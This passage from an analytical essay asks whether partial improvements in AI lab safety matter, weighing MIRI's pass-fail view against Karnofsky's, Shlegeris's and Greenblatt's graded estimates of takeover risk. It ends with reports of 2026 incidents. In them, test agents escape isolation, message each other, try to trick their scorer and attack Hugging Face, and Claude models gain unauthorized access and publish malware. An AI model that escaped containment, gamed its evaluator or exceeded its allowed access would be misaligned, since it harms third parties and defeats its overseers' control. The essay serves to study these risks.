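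Arnold mainly compares labs with hospitals. A report from Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, shows its rate of serious safety events falling over eight years of changes to management and culture. Arnold is not sure what the measure means or whether to believe the results. But if it took eight years in a field where everyone can see a patient die, an AI lab would have to start early, and Arnold knew people who expected AGI in less time than that. Biology laboratories are less encouraging. A former worker told Arnold that staff generally put in the least safety effort they could get away with, while managers argued for the lowest safety category they could justify. A commenter on Arnold's essay described a laboratory that handled dangerous pathogens, where they had seen people grow careless because nothing bad had happened so far.

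The hospital case shows that a good safety culture takes years to build, but not that a partial one is worthless. If the Iowa figures are right, the hospitals were already harming fewer patients halfway through the programme. Arnold reaches a pass-fail verdict only by also assuming that there are many separate ways to fail with AI and that one is enough. The essay's advice is more graded than its verdict, because Arnold tells researchers with little control over their company that improving the culture "on the margins" is still useful.

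Arnold also thought that staff at the labs placed organizational adequacy somewhere in their top seven priorities, when it needed to be in the top three. Arnold admits that the essay may not argue this persuasively, since the claim comes from a decade of trying to change cultures and seeing how hard it was. In 2026 Anthropic removed from its scaling policy its earlier commitments to pause under certain conditions, which fits Arnold's diagnosis. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticizes the plan itself, arguing that companies which rely on AI to solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves.

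### The year in which a leak is fatal

The third premise explains why Yudkowsky sets such a high standard for secrecy and security. In the scenario he considers most likely, a project with a working AGI needs at least another year to align it for even one limited task. During that year, the project builds in safeguards and gives up some capability to keep the AI's workings transparent. Somebody who stole the code could undo both and run the system at full power without waiting.

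Yudkowsky sees "an extremely good chance" that the world would be destroyed even if the code leaked only to a few intelligence agencies or corporate spies. He thinks that at least one government would come to the wrong conclusion about alignment, and that each would fear the others were about to act.

Several steps in this reasoning are open to question. A government that understood what it had stolen would have reason to keep the safeguards, since removing them would kill its leaders too. It would also need enough computing power to run the system. Yudkowsky guesses the length of the dangerous period and does not derive it from anything. If the period were a month, or if the AI could not destroy the world even at full power, a lab could survive with much weaker security. The reply about mutual fear has some force, because a government that expects its rival to remove the safeguards may remove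 them first.

Even if Yudkowsky is right on all these points, the danger of leaks cannot by itself make improvements worthless. Suppose survival requires that nobody steal the system and that the lab then succeed in aligning it. A lab with a 50 percent chance of preventing theft and a 60 percent chance of alignment has a 30 percent chance of survival, and perfect security would raise that to 60 percent. If the chance of alignment is only 1 percent, perfect security raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 1 percent. If leaks are fatal, security is therefore more valuable for a lab that is good at alignment than for one that would destroy the world with its own AI anyway, because in the second case a theft mostly changes who destroys it.

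### Where MIRI places the labs

The argument therefore depends heavily on the labs' starting point. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind on several dimensions. He considered OpenAI's safety research significantly better but, as far as he knew, useless for serious AGI. He thought that neither lab had left "the basement" on alignment mindset and that both had a long way to go on commitment to the common good. If he had a lot of money and wanted to make something of OpenAI, he would probably have taken the researchers who could pass screening and founded a separate organization. These verdicts are now nine years old, predate Anthropic, and describe much smaller organizations.

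MIRI has since become more pessimistic. In 2022, Bensinger wrote under Yudkowsky's list that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority, because it had less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of an agreement between governments. In its communications strategy that year, MIRI wrote that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent destruction. This is also a pass-fail claim, but the bar now applies to governments instead of labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the kind of agreement MIRI has in mind, which would halt dangerous advances until development could continue without the risk of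 catastrophe.

MIRI's recent statements differ in strength. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no exception for a lab that gets lucky. In May 2026, however, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A 60 percent chance of catastrophe would fit that description, and would put a lab on the slope of the curve, where improvements reduce the risk.

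*Resources for Chapter 11*, on the book's website, gives the title of the chapter on the labs as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the AI researcher Yann LeCun's plan to make AI submissive is too vague to criticize properly, which they call a common fault in alignment plans. Elon Musk's company xAI hoped to build an AI that cares about truth. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping humans happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

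Some people inside the labs agree that the labs lack a plan. In September 2026 Axios reported a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course for one. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, which is alarming but far from near-certainty, even though he accepts MIRI's central complaint about his own company. A lab can lack a plan without being on the floor of the curve if researchers may still find one or the problem may be easier than they fear.

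The behaviour of current models is another possible reason for hope. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though its title shows that the author doesn't think this settles the matter. MIRI can respond with Yudkowsky's reasoning in *AGI Ruin*. If the worst problems appear only in more capable systems, we would see good behaviour now whether or not disaster is coming.

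In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that arguments of this kind cannot be falsified. They have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their objection has some force. If good behaviour in today's models is no evidence of safety, bad behaviour in the same models cannot be strong evidence of danger, and MIRI has to rest its case on theory. MIRI's claim that labs have no plan is easier to check, and Hubinger's statement supports it. The further claim that a lab without a plan has almost no chance of success has no comparable support.

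### How much depends on organizations

Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, argues that the case for pessimism does not depend much on how people behave. He was answering Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a funder of AI safety work, who had remarked that MIRI's argument seemed almost more about sociology than computer science. Bensinger replies that the strong claims are technical. Alignment is very hard, and so is the deployment problem of how to use the first powerful AI to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. The argument needs only weak claims about people, such as that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would.

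If Bensinger is right, technical difficulty determines where the bar is, and the labs' faults determine only how far below it they are. He concedes that evidence of how few people work on alignment will not persuade anyone who thinks the problem is easy. Someone could also accept every criticism of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and still hold the graded conception, if they think a mediocre lab has a fair chance of succeeding.

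The conclusion that improvements bring almost no benefit therefore follows from only two of the four premises, that labs are on the floor and that their leaders will not acquire the caution needed to leave it. The other two, that failures can't be corrected and that leaks are dangerous, raise the bar but don't show that a lab that gets halfway there gains nothing. Arnold's evidence about companies mainly supports the claim that labs will stay where they are. Whether they are on the floor depends on how hard alignment is, which no study of organizations can settle.

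Stefan Schubert, who also criticized Bensinger, thought MIRI should be less confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. He argued that the outcome depends partly on how society responds, and that nobody knows this well enough to be nearly certain of catastrophe. Bensinger grants that this uncertainty is one of the biggest reasons he still has any hope. But he thinks society would have to do so much, including so many things it has never done before, that he can expect it to fail without knowing how. Even if a panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055, he would still very much expect catastrophe.

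His answer works if enough separate things have to go right. If society must meet seven independent requirements and has an even chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting them all is less than 1 percent, even though nobody could predict the outcome for any one of them. With only two such requirements, the chance is 25 percent, and a lab that made society more likely to meet one of them would be doing something worthwhile. Bensinger writes that alignment and deployment each require getting "a large number of things right", but he does not say how many, or how often success at one would bring success at the others.

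## The argument that every improvement counts

Holden Karnofsky argues for the graded conception in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thinks one early success could lead to most of the others, because if people can get useful work out of the first AI systems that are roughly as capable as a human, those systems can help with whatever remains. The title plays on Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity", the idea that humanity is doomed but should at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky thinks humanity might put up a terrible fight and survive anyway, as he explained in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025.

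Karnofsky sees a "nontrivial" chance, meaning more than 10 percent, of avoiding an AI takeover (in which AI systems seize control of the world) even if the field hardly grows and there are no surprising discoveries. In the interview, he scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10, but still put the odds of things going well at roughly 50-50 if humanity stays reckless. He argues that we "aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every improvement helps. At a 10 percent chance of success, that curve already has more than a third of its maximum steepness.

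### How luck could be enough

Karnofsky divides the task into two stages. A lab first has to build AI that is about as capable as a human and doesn't try to seize power. People then have to stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI, and keep AI safe as it becomes more capable than humans.

He thinks the initial alignment problem could be easy or even nonexistent, but it could also be extremely hard. The difficulty depends largely on training. Labs train a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing what people approve of. Training may teach the model to deceive its supervisors if deception earns more reward, but if they are hard to fool, it may simply learn to do what they want, an idea it has probably already picked up from human writing. Labs also have commercial reasons to give accurate feedback and look for bad behaviour, since a misbehaving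 product can lead to lawsuits.

In 2023 the most capable models had gone through very little reinforcement learning. Karnofsky counted this in favour of this hope, though he guessed that the situation would get worse. Two years later he granted that reinforcement learning makes power-seeking somewhat more likely, but noted that labs mostly trained models on short tasks, where a model has little chance to learn that gathering money or influence is useful. He expected the tasks to get longer. He is moved most by the argument that AI will become dangerous because people will eventually tell it to make money by any means and reward whatever works. So a more cautious lab can make its own task easier, because the difficulty depends partly on how the lab chooses to train its models.

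A lab that succeeded would have a huge new workforce of human-level AIs, which Karnofsky suggests could do thousands or even millions of person-years of work within a few months. They might find a cheap way to align much more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments enforce strict standards. They might also close security holes so well that people could contain even very capable AI. Aligned systems would then outnumber misaligned ones and could help keep it that way. The same workforce could also speed up dangerous research, but Karnofsky replies that safety research need not keep pace for long, because one decisive result could be enough.

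The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that humanity faces a series of risks, including people who use AI to seize power and the inventions that AI would bring, and that solving one doesn't solve the rest. Karnofsky answered that cooperative AI would help with all of them. In the earlier example of seven requirements, each with an even chance of being met, the chance of survival is less than 1 percent. If meeting the first requirement raises the chance of meeting each of the other six to 95 percent, the chance of survival rises to about 37 percent. If it raises them only to 70 percent, the chance of survival is about 6 percent. Karnofsky has shown how survival could be likely, but nobody knows whether the AIs would help enough to make it so.

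### Three objections and the burden of proof

Karnofsky considers three common reasons for thinking his picture hopeless. One is that AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has aligned human-level systems to help them. He expects progress to be explosive by historical standards, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something far beyond it, but he thinks a large AI workforce could achieve a great deal in those months. It would be safer if the AIs first multiplied while staying at about human level, but he thinks it more likely that each AI would become more capable.

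Soares has argued to Karnofsky that AI can hardly reach human level without acquiring ambitious goals that conflict with ours. Karnofsky finds this plausible but does not expect it by default. The remaining objection is that attack may be easier than defence, so a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky replies that people willing to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves appear from time to time, but none has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale.

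Karnofsky considers each objection less than 50 percent likely to be right. If all three had a 50 percent chance and were independent, there would be a 12.5 percent chance that none of them was right, which is just above his 10 percent. He doesn't do this calculation himself. He could imagine being about 70 percent confident of Soares's view if he had thought about it much more, and that change alone would reduce the 12.5 percent to 7.5. But an objection can be right without making survival impossible.

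Karnofsky also thinks the burden of proof falls more on his opponents than on him. He argues that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, and that assuming people make little effort leaves most of the future open, so anyone who calls a takeover nearly certain needs a strong reason. This is a fair standard for a claim of near-certainty, but it doesn't establish any particular probability. The argument also depends on which outcome counts as specific. Bensinger, who believes that many things must go right, would say that survival is the specific event and that Karnofsky has to explain how humanity will achieve such an unlikely outcome.

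### The torn bednet

Karnofsky expects even the best labs to have imperfect security and to employ some incompetent or reckless people in frightening jobs. He compares this to a bednet with gaping holes. Such a net may still help, and even someone whose net doesn't help may not get malaria. He writes that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, including organizations he helped to build and the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

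How much a torn net helps depends on the number of mosquitoes. Suppose each bite carries a 1 percent risk of infection and the net stops half the bites. The net raises the chance of escaping infection from 82 to 90 percent for someone who would otherwise get 20 bites, but only from almost zero to less than 1 percent for someone who would otherwise get 1,000. The comparison therefore supports the graded conception much more strongly if labs will face a few serious dangers than if they will face hundreds.

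In the interview, Karnofsky added the example of COVID, where he thinks governments handled most things badly but scientists quickly produced a vaccine. This shows that people can get through a danger without managing it well, but not that slightly better management is worth much. If the outcome depends mostly on the technology, how well people behave may matter very little.

*Success without dignity* has the same gap. Karnofsky writes that we could be doomed even if our efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and fine even if they go about as badly as possible. Suppose alignment is so easy in 45 percent of possible worlds that any lab would manage it, and so hard in another 45 percent that no lab would. Humanity's chance of survival is then at least 45 percent, but better labs can affect the outcome only in the remaining 10 percent. To show that every improvement counts, Karnofsky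 has to describe how particular improvements could change the outcome.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Karnofsky does this in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which appeared later in 2023. When people ask him for the plan to avoid catastrophe, he answers that a plan suits a task that fails by default. Starting a company needs a plan because it certainly won't happen if nobody acts, and it requires several identifiable steps. Karnofsky doesn't think AI risk is like this, so he offers a playbook, meaning a set of measures that each help on their own. Any success with one measure helps, and more success helps more, even if people badly neglect the others. His four measures are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security.

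MIRI's definition of adequacy is much closer to a plan, since a project has to meet every condition on the list. Karnofsky's playbook resembles the plans with several paths that *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends. For three of his four measures, he describes a success so large that it could put humanity in a very good position even if the other measures were going poorly. For the fourth, security, he offers only a "somewhat far-fetched" case in which someone builds an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AIs more capable than humans. Better security mainly gives the other measures time to work, so it helps most when they are going well.

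He still expects a lot from it. He considered the state of security rough in 2023 and thought that a handful of highly effective people could make a very large difference. A lab could probably make stealing a finished AI system difficult and unreliable for a government, so that it would take months or more. Besides taking the weights, the thieves might also have to reproduce the tools and procedures that the lab had built around the model. A system of international standards could also include retaliation against countries that attempted such a theft.

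Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that a delay of months is useless to a lab that needs years. But the lab will not know in advance how long it needs. Suppose making its system safe could take anywhere from 1 to 24 months, with each month equally likely. Every extra month before the theft then adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that the lab finishes in time. The delay is worthless only if the lab would almost certainly fail to finish in time even with it.

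Karnofsky includes a warning about such delays from the researcher Carl Shulman's comments on safety standards. Shulman points out that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least fourfold a year, so a developer who ignores the standards and has one-sixteenth of the leader's resources could reach the same level of danger in one to two years, or sooner if growth has accelerated. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops never faced this problem, because the countries that kept using those technologies did not outgrow everyone else within a few years. Shulman still thinks an extra 3, 6 or 12 months would be worth having, since researchers might get alignment to work in that time.

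Karnofsky calls helping careful AI companies the trickiest measure. A lab that kept up with its rivals but worried much more about alignment could fund safety research and work out security practices for other labs to copy. If it led by several months, it could use that time to have its AIs do safety research. But a lab can also do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders deserve trust. Those leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to have influence later. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic and owns significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic, so readers have reason to discount his view of careful labs more than his view of security.

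Much of the benefit would come from other labs copying the careful one. Wiblin suggested in the interview that the most reckless of the leading companies might decide the outcome regardless of what Anthropic did. Karnofsky agreed that this would be largely true if Anthropic's safety measures stayed at Anthropic. If they spread, he expected the safer AIs to have most of the resources and to contain the dangerous ones, much as police contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. He hoped that the least careful companies would be behind in capability, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem". His argument is therefore stronger for a security practice that every lab can cheaply adopt than for one that only a rich and worried lab would adopt.

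### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers a company whose leaders hardly care about safety. He distinguishes four situations that a lab might be in.

| Situation | How the lab treats the risk from misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| Safety case | It wants less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent if they try hard to get around its safety measures |
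| Rushed reasonable developer | It takes the risk seriously but is in too much of a hurry to apply safety measures carefully |
| Rushed unreasonable developer | It is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them |
| Existential war | It would as soon lose to a takeover by AI as to its enemy |

Shlegeris doubts that competition will let labs reach the standard in the top row, the one people usually have in mind when discussing proving a system safe. He therefore considers a rushed and unreasonable company in which ten employees are seriously worried about misaligned AI. The company pays lip service to the danger. Like many startups, it lets employees pursue their own projects, but the ten have little political capital and can at most make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire. Their safety measures must use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them having 3 percent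 of the company's computing power. The measures must also require very little from colleagues, or the company will reverse them.

Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful, and that "ten is much better than zero". People outside the company could multiply their effect by developing safety methods for them to adopt. By Yudkowsky's standards the company fails completely, and these ten employees are in much the same position as Coral's outside adviser. Shlegeris accepts that they would lose arguments with the company, so he concludes that they should stick to work that doesn't cause arguments.

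Several commenters doubted that much work of this kind exists. One, citing experience at Google, said that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without disturbing everyone else's work. In a fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people, the commenter argued, the ten would have to pester other teams just to find out what was going on. The commenter allowed one partial exception: checking the company's own use of its models after the fact. Another person replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most. But a different commenter agreed with the objection, because engineers who have just got something working don't want to risk breaking it for no benefit to themselves.

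Commenters also thought 3 percent of the computing power was far too generous. Ten people among 1,000 researchers are 1 percent of the staff, so 1 percent is a natural starting point. The commenter with experience at Google lowered this to about 0.3 percent, since safety work needs less computing power than building new models and the company would value it less. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure replied that the team could get more than its share because some of its requests would be so obviously reasonable.

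This disagreement matters less than the one about colleagues, because the critic believed that a team could do useful safety work with only 0.3 percent. But if every useful measure annoys somebody, a team without political capital may achieve little whatever its budget. The critic also expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a defender of the essay agreed that some of the ten would need political savvy that is unusual in the field. So the essay makes a good case that ten well-chosen people could help, but its claim that they would substantially reduce the risk is a guess.

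Shlegeris has since become more hopeful about the available methods and less hopeful about companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, quotes him on this change. Five years earlier, he thought solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now sees about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that would probably remove most of the problem. But he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many measures companies will have the time or appetite to carry out.

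The essay also cites SaferAI's ratings of AI companies. Anthropic scores highest, at 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices found at any of its rivals would score 59 percent. A lab could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything. However, the scores measure a lab's practices, and don't measure how much the probability of survival would rise between 35 and 59 percent.

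A commenter doubted that current best practices are sufficient. The essay's author replied that the claim covers only AI at present and near-term levels of capability, and agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. MIRI can therefore accept that the 40 measures would make the next few models much safer and still expect catastrophe later. Karnofsky argues that making those models safer also helps with the later danger, because he expects them to do the research needed to address it. If they can't do that research, the 40 measures may do little to reduce the danger that concerns MIRI.

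### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood, has estimated the benefit of more effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans for different amounts of political will and estimates the risk of an AI takeover under each.

| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety work | Estimated takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
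| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures time for safety work | 1 to 3 years | in between |
| C | A leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | in between |
| D | Very little support; a small team inside the company has limited computing power | – | about 45% |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | – | 75% |

Plans A and B depend on governments, so how well a lab is run matters most in the bottom three rows. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) describes a Plan C scenario that assumes a responsible company is in the lead and its leaders are willing to make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Under Plan D, the company's leaders make no such sacrifice, and the work falls to a team like the one Shlegeris describes.

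The percentages are Greenblatt's judgements, and he has already changed one of them considerably. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by July 2026 he put the risk under Plan A at about 19 percent, so moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 26 percentage points of risk instead of 38. The essay relies on Greenblatt because he has an excellent record of forecasting AI capabilities, but nobody has a record of forecasting takeovers, so the direction of his estimates is more credible than their size. The essay adds that each increase in political will between Plan D and Plan A brings a worthwhile improvement.

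The 30-point difference in risk between Plan E and Plan D is weaker evidence than it seems that ten people are much better than none. Greenblatt is estimating the risk in two kinds of world, and a company that tolerates ten worried employees probably differs in other ways from one that has none. For example, its leaders may be more open to evidence. If so, part of the difference in risk comes from the leaders, and persuading ten people to join the worse company would not lower its risk from 75 to 45 percent.

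### The starting point

Greenblatt gives humanity a one-in-four chance of avoiding takeover even with almost no effort. Karnofsky starts from a similarly favourable position because he thinks an AI can be misaligned without trying to take over. He compares AIs with people, who have plenty of bad desires and still do useful and peaceful work. In the 2025 interview, he said the "logistic success curve" assumes that an AI ruthlessly maximizes something, so everyone dies unless it maximizes exactly the right thing. He said he had tried hard to understand this view but had not managed to.

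Karnofsky also thinks that events support his argument. An old chart, well known in the field, showed AI going from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein and beyond in almost no time. He considers the chart falsified. He thinks AI passed the village idiot with GPT-4 in 2023, and more than two years later researchers still had systems that were clever enough to show early forms of the problem but too weak to take over. A lab can use such a period to learn, which makes each improvement in how it studies its models more valuable.

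Yudkowsky's reply in *AGI Ruin* still applies, because a long period with manageable systems doesn't show what will happen when a lab builds one it can't stop. A supporter of the pass-fail conception can therefore accept nearly everything Karnofsky, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say about particular improvements, and object only that they assume a favourable position on the curve. Delaying thieves by six months is valuable if the lab has a fair chance of using the time well, and ten worried employees are valuable if their company isn't almost certain to fail anyway. In Greenblatt's original estimates, going from almost no effort to ten years of international cooperation raises the odds of survival about fortyfold, from 1:3 to roughly 13:1. If the odds started at 1:1,000,000, as for Coral's drone company, the same improvement would leave humanity with a 0.004 percent chance of survival.

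## What the record of organizations shows

The available evidence about the success curve comes from the record of other organizations that handle dangerous technology, and from smaller failures at the AI labs themselves. Better evidence would come from comparing survival rates across hundreds of worlds whose labs differed in adequacy and all had an AI able to cause a catastrophe. That comparison is impossible because there is only one world, and it has not yet had such a catastrophe.

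### Aircraft carriers, reactors and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied three organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but hardly ever did: the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organizations. Karlene Roberts, one of the group, suggested counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as high-reliability if the count is in the tens of thousands.

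Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later traced this reliability to five habits. Staff treat small errors as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, and watch what is happening on the front line. The organization keeps resources ready to recover from mistakes, and in a crisis it lets whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are so complex that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however good the managers are. Extra safety devices can make this more likely,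 because they add parts that interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, but Sagan found a string of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm rang as an order to take off, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

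The five habits in high reliability theory seem to support the graded conception, since an organization can adopt them one at a time and expect each to catch some errors. But the Berkeley group's original definition of a high-reliability organization resembled MIRI's pass-fail conception. Many organizations have some of the features on the group's list, but only a high-reliability organization has all of them at once. The group chose its cases for their success, so it could not measure how an organization with half the features would have done. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied the stricter form of the theory to AI, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization to avoid catastrophic errors.

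On Perrow's theory, better management makes little difference in the long run. This resembles the pass-fail conception, except that no standard of management is high enough to pass. Managers can lower the risk only by making the technology simpler or less tightly coupled, or by giving it up. Giving it up is close to what MIRI now asks governments to do with frontier AI. But even if accidents are inevitable, how often they happen still matters. If a plant averaged one disaster every 50 years and better management halved that rate, the chance of getting through the next ten years without one would rise from 82 to 90 percent. That gain is worth having if somebody might find a safer technology in that time.

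### Ordinary injuries

Disasters are too rare for good statistics, so many researchers study everyday accidents instead. They often measure safety climate, workers' shared sense of how seriously their employer takes safety. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* reports that a better climate goes with a lower risk of accidents, but the coefficient is only −0.112, compared with about 0.63 for conflict at work and for heavy workloads.

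Surveys of this kind can't easily separate the effects of the safety climate from those of the job. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* covers 5,512 workers in South Korea and classes the climate as unfavourable when a worker reported two or more safety problems. That applied to 34 percent of all the workers and 44 percent of those who worked more than 52 hours a week. Long hours could cause injuries whatever the employer's attitude to safety.

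Research on government inspections comes closer to testing a partial improvement, because researchers can look for the effects of an inspection. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* pools 12 studies and finds that the risk of injury was 25 percent lower at inspected workplaces than at others. The plausible range is wide, from 3 to 43 percent, and the studies differ from one another far more than chance would explain. The two most recent studies give a reduction of only 11 percent. Even so, injuries apparently fell at inspected workplaces, although an inspection doesn't turn a factory into a high-reliability organization. The graded conception would predict this result.

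Ordinary injuries and disasters can have different causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year from falls and cuts, and an explosion once every 50 years on average. A campaign about ladders and gloves could halve the injuries without changing the risk of an explosion. A commenter on Arnold's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) makes a similar complaint about hospitals, which may have cut a few easily counted errors almost to zero while their overall error rate stayed high.

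People can also draw the wrong lesson from a good record. NASA used to sort glitches into known and new ones, and its staff played down the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a routine problem with tiles. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern in the years before the loss of Challenger. She called it the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to accept an unsafe practice because it hasn't yet ended in disaster. If this happens at a lab, a decline in small incidents might make a large one more likely.

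### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

Arnold spent about ten hours on the research for *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* and reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft carriers, reactors, control towers and hospitals repeat roughly the same work, and a mistake usually causes an accident soon afterwards. Arnold's main doubt was that AI research lacks this repetition and quick feedback. Arnold thought designing new aircraft might be a better comparison than flying them, but did not know where to find research on it.

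Some of the habits might not transfer either. Leaving decisions to the person who knows most works on a flight deck, but the best designer of AI systems at a lab may lack the alignment mindset that Yudkowsky considers essential. The figures from the Iowa hospitals, where serious safety events fell to zero, are also less reliable than they look. The count depended on staff to report unusual events, and physicians, who had no formal training in doing so, mostly told a nurse.

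Engineers take another approach to equipment that has to work the first time. Before sending a sensor into the sun's outer atmosphere, they write down what it must do in every condition it will meet, work out why the design should do it, and check their reasoning with tests on the ground. Nobody can write such a specification for an AI whose purpose is to run a company or invent things, because its owners don't know in advance what it ought to do. Tests can't make up for the missing specification if the AI will later face situations unlike any it was tested in.

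Engineers could still make a model reliable in narrower ways, such as resisting one kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. That would make everyday use safer, but, as with the refinery's ladders, it would lower the chance of catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have come through something the engineers had prepared for.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Hundreds of them got around the isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

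METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices along with Greenblatt, who had made the estimates of takeover risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Some 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's developers, and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

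According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on July 19, three days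 after Hugging Face announced a breach.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth, from January. An outside partner built all these tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

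Axios reports that Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes further unauthorized actions by both companies' models during security evaluations. The evidence about Google is less specific. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

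| | OpenAI's July incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the internet | They found flaws in the isolation | A mistake had left a connection open |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 in the attack | Seven runs, each with a single agent |
| Safeguards used in public products | Largely absent | Cyber safeguards absent |
| How the lab found out | An alert, after the attack on Hugging Face was over | A search of past records |

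Both labs then stopped some of their work. OpenAI delayed major training runs and locked away the weights of the model most responsible. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra and security-related workloads on hold until they met its new standard. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes pausing outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, riskier parts of training. Anthropic also built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect.

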